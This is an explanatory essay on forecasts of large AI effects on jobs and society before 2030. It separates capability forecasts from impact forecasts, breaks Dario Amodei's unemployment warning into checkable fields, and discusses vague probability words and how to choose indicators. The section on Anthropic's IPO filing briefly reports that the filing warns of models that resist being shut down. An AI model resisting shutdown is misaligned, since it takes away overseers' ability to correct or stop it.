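# Forecasts of large AI effects on society before 2030: how they are made and checked when no AGI threshold is given

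## What these forecasts are and why they name no capability threshold

Forecasts of large AI effects before 2030 are predictions that artificial intelligence will substantially change employment, economic growth, science or daily life by then. Company executives, economists, AI researchers and amateur forecasters make them in interviews, essays, surveys and social media posts. Many of these people never state how capable AI has to become before the change happens. People more commonly ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and assume that upheaval will follow. AGI is a contested term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

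An impact forecast is a prediction about an effect of AI on society, while a capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that a forecast depends on, such as "matches humans at nearly all work". An impact forecast can include a threshold ("once AI can do any office job, unemployment will double") or omit one.

### Three kinds of statement

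Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, compiled a list of predictions that people made about AI in 2025. In one of them, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. This is a capability forecast. It does not cover jobs or economic growth, and it could come true in a year when neither changed.

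Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as an example of the alarm in the industry. His is an impact forecast that anyone can check against the unemployment rates governments publish. Daniel Faggella, another entry on Taylor's list, was nearly certain that in under five years "the entire world will be rattled to its foundation". He also forecast an impact, but he gave neither a threshold nor a measure, and no official statistic would show whether he was right.

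The wording often makes it hard to tell whether a forecast is about what AI will be able to do or about its effects on society. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that AI would "be able to replace >50% of humans" within five years. That is a forecast about ability, though it sounds like one about mass unemployment, and it could come true even if all of those people kept their jobs. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, similarly called it near guaranteed that by the end of the decade models would be capable of automating any white-collar job. Words like "able to", "capable of" and "could" matter because they determine what evidence counts.

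Forecasters call the decision about whether a prediction came true its resolution. Resolution criteria are the written rule, ideally set beforehand, for what evidence decides this. An indicator is a measured quantity that the rule uses. For example, Guive Assadi gave a chance below 30% that US unemployment would exceed 10% for any six-month span in the next five years. He supplied most of a rule by giving an indicator (the unemployment rate), a place, a level, a duration and a deadline, but he doesn't specify whether the rate must exceed 10% in each of the six months or only on average.

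Forecasts can also be resolved by a person's judgment instead of an indicator. Michael Druggan made a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by 31 December 2030. Both sides agreed that a mathematician who posts as littmath would settle the bet by giving his opinion on that day.

A prediction is an open claim until it comes true or its deadline passes. At the end of 2026, nearly all predictions for 2030 are open. Amodei's warning could come true early if unemployment jumped next year, but it cannot fail before its deadline. Faggella's prediction also has a deadline, but it could not be shown to be false even after that date.

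### The cluster around 2030

Taylor has collected and evaluated AI predictions every year since 2023. She observed from the 2025 batch that there is "a significant cluster of people predicting very large AI effects by 2030" and that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term. The declining usefulness of the term, in her view, makes it more important to operationalise predictions, which means wording them precisely enough for a third party to check.

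She calls her list a convenience sample and notes that people who publish striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. The cluster is therefore good evidence that the view is common among people who speak publicly, but poor evidence of how common it is among people who know the field.

Many of her sixteen entries for 2030 are about what AI will be able to do, such as making original conjectures in science or writing number theory papers good enough for a leading journal. Forecasters who predicted more dramatic effects were less likely to give numbers, and only two entries attach a figure to a measurable effect on society. One is from Assadi, who was betting against a large effect. The other is from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys. Its expert panel expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% and the share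 of work hours done with AI's help to rise from 2% to 18%.

### What speaks for leaving the threshold out

People do not agree on what AGI means, and the disagreement took on practical importance when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, the reply was that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did under an agreement with Microsoft, and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Altman had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined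 term" only days before. He had been making similar comments since August 2025, when, according to Gizmodo, he called it "not a super useful term".

Outside assessors also disagreed. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim. Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in its most favourable setup, but the benchmark's organisers said publicly that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

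Brockman's view implies that Altman's forecast of "AGI by 2029" came true with more than two years to spare, while the AGI Society considers it still open. Both sides have seen the same model and the same test scores, so more testing may not settle the disagreement. If a forecaster had written "unemployment will pass 10% within two years of AGI", readers would now disagree about whether the two years had started.

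In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains how AGI became an unclear threshold. Its definitions sound alike but differ in substance. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The researcher François Chollet defines it by the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, outside the training data. These differences hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any of the definitions, and if abilities had risen evenly, systems might have met them all at about the same time. But AI is now far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so years may pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next. Toner cites serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and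 notes that other serious people still place it a decade or more away.

Definitions of AGI vary even more when older ones are included. *AGI*, a short note from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, quotes a 1997 definition that requires systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first also covered physical work, such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field narrowed it when robotics fell behind. The narrowing matters for forecasts about jobs because a mechanic is exposed under the broader definition but not the narrower one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language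 models. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn.

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the threshold might still come at the wrong time. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews events that a forecaster could choose as the threshold. One is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to the post, this will come after the things that people should be paying attention to. Machines that outperformed humans at every task except plumbing would not meet the threshold, but they could still replace many office workers.

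Effects can also trail far behind ability, because firms and people take time to adopt AI even when it works. Karger and colleagues cite economic research which found that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape economies. They list regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting new systems into old workplaces as possible causes of delay for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that no capability threshold exists at which sudden impacts begin, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), with which both men have ties, summarizes their view as being that long-term diffusion is what matters. If they are right, a 2030 forecast that depends on AGI depends on an event that has little to do with the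 outcome. Even if some threshold does bring rapid change, that change should show up in the effects, so a forecast of the effects would still cover it.

Finally, most people want to know about AI's effects. A paralegal who has lost a job to software gains nothing from learning that it falls short of Chollet's definition, and unemployment offices don't record whether the software meets it. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries in Science News that constant talk of imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI already has. Governance scholars have long used terms for the changes AI makes in society as well as terms for the form the technology takes. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, puts the terms about changes in society in their own category.

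### What the omission costs

A person who forecasts an effect and names no threshold has still made an assumption about ability. Karger and colleagues put it this way: forecasts of AI's economic effects are, unavoidably, joint forecasts about the capabilities of AI systems and their diffusion into the economy. Let C stand for "sufficiently capable AI arrives in time" and E for "the effect occurs by the deadline". Then

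P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C).

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both believe that the effect cannot happen without the ability, so the second term is zero. Anna thinks the ability is 90% likely to come and the effect is 20% likely if it does. Ben thinks the ability is 20% likely to come and the effect is 90% likely if it does. Both publish a forecast of 18%.

Suppose the deadline passes and the predicted effect has not occurred. By Bayes' rule, Anna should now be about 88% confident that capable AI arrived but firms did little with it. Ben should be only about 2% confident of that and conclude that capable AI never arrived. They should draw nearly opposite lessons from the same forecast and outcome, and a reader who has only the published 18% can't tell which lesson the outcome supports.

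If the capable AI arrives in 2027, Anna's forecast should rise only from 18% to 20%, while Ben's should jump to 90%. A reader who doesn't know how a forecaster divided the question therefore can't use the monthly news about AI abilities to update a claim before its deadline.

Forecasting employment requires a further step. Even if firms adopt AI quickly, standard economic models do not settle what happens to jobs in the short run, partly because automating some tasks raises the value of the human work that remains. Forecasters who agree about AI capabilities can still disagree about the economy. Matthew Barnett, who is also on Taylor's list, treats the two separately. He expected *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, to look roughly correct until around 2029, but did not expect US economic growth above 15% in any year up to then.

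The division also matters for policy, which weakens the argument that only effects count. Karger and colleagues observe that retraining schemes may be the best response to slow, patchy adoption, whereas fast and broad automation may call for changes to taxation. If a forecast of 15% unemployment fails and a minister doesn't know why, they can't tell whether the danger was never real or has only been delayed.

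Toner proposes keeping thresholds but making them specific. In her view, people who expect a break should name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as AI research with no human involvement or AI as adaptable as a person, and explain why. This answers the complaint about vague definitions but not the one about timing, because the effects may still arrive before the milestone or long after it. On balance, it is better to forecast the effect itself and give a separate probability for a concrete level of ability, so that forecasters can learn from a miss. Leaving out the threshold only makes the result harder to interpret, but a forecast that has no measure, such as Faggella's, cannot be checked at all.

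Checking a claim like Amodei's takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to record the exact words, the date, the deadline and any hedges, before memory or later retellings change them. The next is to measure the effect, using an indicator, a cut-off and a data source that fit what the speaker meant. Any change then has to be attributed to a cause, since unemployment can reach 10% in an ordinary recession without AI. Where no statistic captures the effect, people named in advance judge it by answering a question that was also set in advance. The next step is to estimate how likely the claim is while it is still open. Once the deadline has passed, both the claim and the estimate are graded against what happened.

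## Recording a claim and taking it apart

Most people heard Amodei's warning second-hand. *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the news site Axios, was based on an interview with him and came out on 28 May 2025. It opens with the widely repeated claim that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That sentence has no quotation marks in the column and is the reporters' summary of what Amodei told them.

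Amodei's quoted words are looser than the reporters' paraphrase, and neither the half nor the five years appears inside quotation marks. He imagined cancer cured, the economy growing at 10% a year, the budget balanced, and "20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters called this "one very possible scenario". He also complained that most of those concerned were "unaware that this is about to happen", which sounds far more certain than "could". Later articles often attribute "bloodbath" to him, but the word is the reporters' and comes from the column's headline.

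A summary by competent reporters is decent evidence of what somebody meant, and Amodei has since repeated the figures, so it is fair to hold him to them. It is less fair to hold him to the column's exact wording, because readers can't know whether he said "wipe out" or something milder.

### The seven fields

A record starts with who spoke, where, and on what day. The claim then goes into seven fields. The effect is what changes, and the size is how much it changes. The population is the group of people or jobs affected, and the place is the country or region. The deadline is the last day on which the claim can still come true. The likelihood is how probable the speaker thinks the claim is. The condition is anything that has to hold first, such as a level of AI ability or the absence of new laws. If the speaker gave no information for a field, it stays empty, and any guess about it goes in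 a separate column.

| Field | Reporters' summary | Amodei's quoted words | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Jobs wiped out; unemployment spikes | People without jobs | Whether vacancies that firms never fill count as jobs wiped out |
| Size | Half of the jobs; 10% to 20% unemployment | 20% | Whether a single bad month is enough |
| Population | All entry-level white-collar jobs; none given for unemployment | "People" | Which jobs are entry-level |
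| Place | None | None | Probably the United States, whose government he was warning |
| Deadline | One to five years, so 28 May 2030 at the latest | None for the 20% | Whether the deadline covers both effects |
| Likelihood | "Could" | None | Any number |
| Condition | None | None | Whether new policy would void the claim |

The claim includes no place or condition, and almost no information about likelihood. Its deadline of "one to five years" could mean that the effect may arrive at any time within that window, or that it will start after one year and finish after five. On both readings the claim stays open until 28 May 2030, so it did not fail when the first anniversary passed without the effect appearing.

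The sentence also contains two claims, one about jobs and one about the unemployment rate. The record should have a separate entry for each, because either could come true without the other. Firms could halve their junior office staff while the people who lost those jobs found others, or a banking crisis could raise unemployment to 12% without hurting junior staff more than anyone else. The upper end of the unemployment range would also require either a very broad definition of entry-level or job losses well beyond entry-level work. In a labor force of 170 million with 4% unemployment, which are roughly the American figures, raising the rate to 10% means about 10 million more unemployed people, and raising it to 20% means about 27 million more. If all of them came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and none of them found other work or stopped looking, there would have to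 be 20 million such jobs to begin with in the first case and 54 million in the second, which is about a third of everyone employed.

A claim copied from a retelling would have differed from the original. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, wrote the same day of unemployment "as high as 20%" within five years, which drops the 10% and the one year. Clare Duffy of CNN kept the years but changed the unemployment range to "as much as 20%". A list of takeaways on the website of the Colorado broadcaster KRDO has "up to 20% in the near future", with no deadline. CNN (2025) headed a clip from its own interview with Amodei with the words "all white collar entry level jobs", which changes the share from half to all. A week later, Fortune (2025) gave the share as "up to 50%".

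The words "up to" matter most here. An unemployment rate of 6% falls outside a range of 10% to 20%, but it is consistent with "up to 20%", as is no change at all. A grader working from these versions could not find Amodei wrong, however little unemployment rose.

### Which version to grade

Amodei has returned to the subject several times, and the fields change from one version to the next. In November 2025 he spoke to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS News again summarized him as believing that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment, but this time gave no percentage for unemployment. He said that "without intervention, it's hard to imagine that there won't be some significant job impact". Quartz quotes him at greater length, including his worry that the impact will be broad and unusually fast, but summarizes him as arguing that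 AI "will erase" half of the jobs.

The high likelihood in that quotation applies to "some significant job impact", a much smaller claim than half of all entry-level jobs. Combining the confidence in the quotation with the size in the summary produces a forecast that Amodei did not make. The quotation also provides the first entry for the condition field, "without intervention".

On 26 January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article that traces the warning's history, quotes the essay's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In Lichtenberg's account, the essay describes AI displacing work from lower skill levels upwards and perhaps leaving a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. This widens the group covered by the claim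 from junior office workers to workers in general.

Amodei's tone changed on 5 May 2026, when he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at a briefing on financial services. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, was there and reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Applied to work, the idea is that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that a system under unusual strain might produce "this big disruption". This version of the claim doesn't specify how many jobs would be lost or by when, and it gives the likelihood only as "it's possible". Lichtenberg points out that the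 caveat undermines the reassurance, because markets and workers need time to adjust before new demand can replace lost jobs.

Amodei returned to his warnings in June when, according to Lichtenberg's July article, he argued that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He also repeated that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, according to a summary of Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a programme dated 10 June. But a photo caption in Lichtenberg's article dates an interview for the same Bloomberg series, at Anthropic's headquarters, to 30 April. If that is the same interview, he repeated the old figures five days before the softer remarks, and only the broadcast came after them. The record should include both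 the date he spoke and the date of publication, or it may wrongly suggest that he changed his mind.

With this many versions, a critic can choose the most extreme and a defender the mildest. To prevent this, the grader follows a fixed rule and grades the earliest version that fills the most fields, keeping its original deadline. Each later version gets a separate, dated entry. If the speaker openly withdraws the claim, the grader records the withdrawal but still grades the original forecast as first stated.

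Earlier versions of a forecast are graded along with the latest one, because otherwise a speaker could escape any miss by restating the claim shortly before the deadline. Good forecasters change their minds, and grading their old statements would punish them for it if the record left out their later ones. Since the record includes these, a speaker who moves to a better forecast gets credit for it from the day of the move.

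For Amodei, the rule selects the statement of 28 May 2025. Its deadline is 28 May 2030, and his later repetitions don't extend it. "Within five years", said in November 2025, runs to November 2030, and "one to five years", said in the spring of 2026, runs to 2031. If he had kept his original view, the window would have shrunk to about four years by then. The unchanged window may mean that he revised his estimate, or it may just be a phrase he repeats. Recording each statement separately lets a grader see which forecasts have expired. The condition in his November statement doesn't apply to the May one, although he already hints at a condition in the Axios interview.

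Statements by other people at the company belong in their own entries. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote, "I don’t expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", adding that this was at least not because of AI. His forecast and the warnings from Amodei, the chief executive, can both come true, although Lichtenberg contrasts them, because McCrory's year ends in July 2027 and Amodei's period runs until 2030. McCrory's forecast includes a deadline and a qualification about cause, but it doesn't define how large a "noticeably" higher rate would be.

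Anthropic also published three scenarios for the economy about two months before its stock-market flotation in November 2026. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a critical opinion piece, describes the most extreme as having annual growth of 15% and nearly one in five knowledge workers out of a job by 2030. That share is close to Amodei's 20%, but it applies to a smaller population. Servaas Storm, an economist whom Truthdig asked about the scenarios, put the unemployment at more than one in nine American workers, or about 11%. Truthdig gives no probability for any of the scenarios, so they can't be recorded as Anthropic's expectations.

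### Verbs and moving deadlines

Scott Alexander's forecast of what AI "will be able to replace" was about ability. Taylor's list also contains a claim about an effect. The poster kimmonismus wrote that, given six more months to become faster and more reliable, the AI agent Manus "will replace 50% of all white collar jobs". Taylor could mark this claim false without testing what Manus could do. To check Alexander's forecast, people would have to agree on what replacing a person requires, and on how to establish that AI could do it where no employer had tried.

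Reporters and readers easily mistake a forecast of what AI will be able to do for a forecast of what will happen. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his company would probably have an AI that year that could act as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Axios introduced the quotation by writing that he and others had said mid-level coders "will be unnecessary soon". One commenter on Taylor's list saw a similar risk of misreading in Anthropic's prediction of systems with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. The commenter took it to mean only that AI could do tasks that laureates finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks. It is easily read as a promise of prize-winning discoveries, which the commenter said take laureates years.

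Executives often give deadlines relative to the present. Zuckerberg also guessed that AI would write most of the code going into Meta's work on coding agents "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months". Taylor's list dates the statement only to 2025, so the 18 months could end anywhere from July 2026 to June 2027, and a grader needs the original recording to find the exact day. The population is also narrow, because he was talking about the code for one set of projects. A headline about "most of Meta's code" would have changed the claim.

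Some forecasts specify a period of time but not when it starts. Taylor first filed a prediction by the research group Forethought under 2035, because it described a century of progress packed into ten years. A reader objected that the ten years begin only when transformative AI arrives. Taylor had mistaken this condition for a deadline, and because the prediction gave no date for the condition, it could stay open forever. She replaced the entry with a different Forethought prediction.

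Likelihoods also get lost when people copy forecasts. Another person on the list wrote in to say he had given his forecast a likelihood of about 75% and a deadline of 1 February 2026. The list's quotation included the six-month timeframe but left out the 75%.

Some speakers give more than one date, which shows how their confidence changes over time. In a discussion of automating white-collar work, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Fortune described an outcome as "very likely in two, but it seems almost overdetermined in five". He was more confident about five years than two, and both forecasts were conditional on having enough of the right kinds of data. A range such as "one to five years" doesn't show whether the speaker thinks year two is any likelier than year four.

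### What "could" and "likely" mean to readers

Intelligence agencies faced this problem decades before AI companies did. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

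He proposed giving each phrase a number. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" would mean 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with its own margin. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things they could not assign odds to, and objected when colleagues added adjectives such as "serious" to it.

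Later tests showed that readers do not share such a scale unless someone gives it to them. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer describes a test with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

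Publishing a scale that defines probability words helps readers less than putting the numbers in the sentence itself. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Even with the definitions available, readers typically put it well below that. They came closer when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. Budescu and colleagues repeated the study in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and again found that readers came closer to the defined meanings when the words appeared with numbers.

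"Could" is a harder case than "likely" because it sets no lower limit on probability. Even an event with a 1% chance could happen. In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková studied the similar word "can". They showed people a range of outcomes, such as how long a product had lasted, and asked them to complete sentences about how long it "can" or "will" last. For "can", people tended to choose the top of the range, even though few cases reached it. But people who were told only that something "can" happen thought it fairly probable, so a listener may expect an outcome that the speaker meant as an extreme.

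This may well describe how readers took Amodei's figures. A speaker who thinks 20% unemployment is the bad end of the range can honestly say that AI "could" cause it, and readers may believe he expects it. The reporters' phrase, "very possible scenario", is close to the wording that Kent's colleagues read as anything from 20% to 80%. The likelihood field for the warning should therefore contain the word "could" and no number. Guive Assadi put the probability of high unemployment below 30%, which needs no such interpretation and expresses no more confidence about the future than Amodei's warning.

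### Warnings meant to prevent what they describe

Amodei presented his forecast to Axios as a warning, saying "The first step is warn". He compared the task to turning a train by ten degrees, which was possible but had to happen now. A successful warning of this kind prevents the outcome it describes. His claim is a conditional forecast, roughly "if nobody acts, unemployment will reach 10%", so if people do act, low unemployment does not refute it.

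The more likely the government's action was to prevent the harm, the less low unemployment counts against the warning. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the warning is 50% likely to be right, and that unemployment will certainly stay low if it is wrong. The government acts, and unemployment stays low. If the action was certain to prevent the harm, the reader should stay at 50%. If the action had a 50% chance of preventing the harm, the reader should drop to about 33%. If the action could not have prevented the harm, the reader should conclude that the warning was wrong.

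The remedies Amodei proposed are mostly close to the last case. He suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. That would help people who had lost their jobs but do little to save the jobs. The wage insurance and basic income he called for in June 2026 work the same way. Retraining, or persuading firms to use AI to assist staff, might keep some people employed. Axios wrote that none of the solutions discussed would change the reality it had described. So if Congress passed a token tax and unemployment was 5% in 2030, the tax would not excuse the forecast's failure.

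Before the outcome is known, a fair record lists which interventions would count as preventing the predicted disaster. Otherwise almost any new program can be credited with preventing it. It also helps to look at places that did little or nothing. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software before the year 2000 and saw few failures. Countries that had repaired much less also saw few failures, which suggests that the repairs were not the whole explanation.

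A warning can also help bring about what it describes if people believe it. A manager who hears that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts may stop hiring them before AI can do that work. Truthdig cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who expects many people to lose their jobs because an AI salesman has persuaded their boss to replace them, whether or not the software can do the work.

### Why the wording is vague

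Nobody has good data on how fast firms will reorganize around a technology that changes every few months, and a range of 10% to 20% over one to five years looks like an honest attempt to convey that uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't explain why the speakers gave no probability, because a probability is the ordinary way to state uncertainty, and Assadi gave one in a social media post.

A wish to prompt action explains more of the pattern. Someone who wants a government to prepare has reason to stress the bad end of the range and to avoid "will", which would make preparation sound pointless. Such a person would pair a large number with a tentative verb. This explanation also matches the aim Amodei stated, though a stated aim doesn't prove a motive.

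Critics prefer to explain the forecast as a bid for publicity. Amodei anticipated this in the interview, imagining the reply "You're just hyping it up". Axios noted the irony that he had spent the same day on stage praising how well his products could code. The retellings showed that frightening figures spread, but a precise and shocking forecast would attract at least as much publicity as a vague one.

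Truthdig makes a more specific argument about fundraising. It contends that extreme forecasts sustain the investment boom, and reports that Anthropic's filing for its flotation heavily implied a market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. On this view, investors read a forecast that AI can do office work as a sign of revenue, even though the public reads it as a warning of unemployment, so the company has a reason to predict large effects. Fundraising is a weaker explanation for Amodei's call for taxes on AI companies, which he described as against his economic interest.

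The dates do not settle whether the fundraising theory is right. Amodei softened the warning on 5 May 2026, and on 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The company may have been calming investors and regulators before a sale. Lichtenberg suggests a related explanation, that the alarming version had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon, and a simpler one, that Amodei had changed his mind. But Amodei renewed the alarm in June, when the filing was already under way. Investors might welcome talk of replacing workers or fear the backlash to it, so the fundraising theory fits either tone and neither is much evidence for it.

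Securities law gives companies a separate reason to avoid dates and numbers. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor that protects forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections, from private lawsuits. It applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the people suing can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The protection covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company going public is also liable for material errors in its registration statement even if nobody intended to mislead. Judges can still dismiss a claim if the document contained specific warnings, under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution".

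Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning praise or optimism too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. This makes it hard to sue a company for saying "AI will create incredible value". A plaintiff could check "AI will halve our customers' payrolls by 2030", so lawyers who want to reduce risk will strike it out, although it is the only one of the two statements that a forecaster could grade.

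Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, seems more guarded than Amodei's remarks to Axios, which gave figures and years. Its passage on jobs, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, describes disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". Of the seven fields, this supplies only the effect and a hint of its size. The company also wrote "We cannot assure you" that it would achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). After reading the document closely, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and was playing down the danger "quite a lot".

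Anthropic's IPO filing still contains plenty of alarming material. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist being shut down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the list also includes Amodei's own reputation. A risk factor is meant to put investors on notice and normally has no likelihood or deadline, so these warnings are not forecasts. Companies list many risks because investors can sue over a serious one that a company omits, and Jay Ritter, an expert on flotations quoted by CBS News, observes that sprawling lists are common. Companies also choose risk factors with investors in mind. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks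 to everyone else.

A recorder also should not log a company's silence around a share offering as a retreat from earlier claims. When the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about the prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing quiet-period rules, which restrict what a company can say while it is selling shares. The shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put at a record $81.3 billion. Amodei again named economic disruption among the risks of AI in a message that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

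The law accounts well for the gap between the interview and the prospectus but poorly for the interview itself. In May 2025 Anthropic was a private company with no prospectus to protect, and a forecast of national unemployment is very different from the revenue projections that shareholders usually sue over. Cautious lawyers would probably have removed the 10% to 20% and the five years, which make the warning worth recording. The missing probability most likely reflects both real uncertainty and a wish to be heard, though the wording alone can't show how much of each. Now that Anthropic is a public company, it can use the safe harbor for later projections if it attaches the required warnings, so its executives have less legal reason than before to leave the numbers out.

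## Choosing an indicator, a cut-off and a data source

Two honest people could look at the same unemployment figures in June 2030 and disagree about whether Amodei's warning came true, for example if one accepts a single month at 10% and the other requires a lasting rise. To prevent this, someone has to turn the warning, before anyone knows the outcome, into a question that both would answer the same way.

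### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who advise firms and governments on choices under uncertainty, check whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. The question passes if she could answer it without asking or guessing what its words mean. Forecasters now usually call this the clarity test.

The clairvoyance test comes from the circle around Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named decision analysis in the 1960s, and from the nearby Stanford Research Institute. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how analysts there interviewed experts and converted their judgments into probabilities. The glossary of *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) defines the test as asking whether a clairvoyant could state the value of an uncertain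 quantity as a single number "without asking questions for clarification". The manual also counts unstated assumptions among the biases that distort experts' answers. If an expert forecasts next year's sales while silently assuming that there will be no strike, the interviewer records a probability that holds only if that assumption is true.

A Stanford teaching slide, *Clarity Test*, lists quantities to practice on. The price of gasoline in cents per gallon nearly passes the test and needs only a place, a date and a grade of fuel. A computer user's personality, "dominant" or "submissive", fails because no facts would settle the boundary between the two.

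Amodei's warning fails too, despite its numbers, because it doesn't specify a place or a duration. Unemployment of 25% would also be above his range, but hardly anyone would then call him wrong, so the sensible cut-off is "10% or more".

A question that passes the clairvoyant test may still be impossible to settle, because the clairvoyant knows things that nobody measures. She could say how many hours Americans will spend talking to chatbots at work in 2029, but no agency counts them. The question therefore also needs a published source, a date on which to read it, a rule about revisions and a substitute in case the source disappears.

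The staff of the Forecasting Research Institute take care over the questions for their Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), but at least one was still flawed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked the panel what percentage of instructional hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. They left the answers out of their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation". They had also found no official reporting on the time pupils spend with such tools, so the question would have been hard to resolve even if everyone had understood it.

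### Indicators and what they miss

Government agencies publish most of the indicators that suit forecasts for 2030. An exception is the share of work hours assisted by AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate this share from a quarterly survey. They post it on the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Indicator | Publisher | First figure | Later revisions |
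|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Usually the first Friday of the next month | Yearly, going back five years, mostly by 0.1 or 0.2 points |
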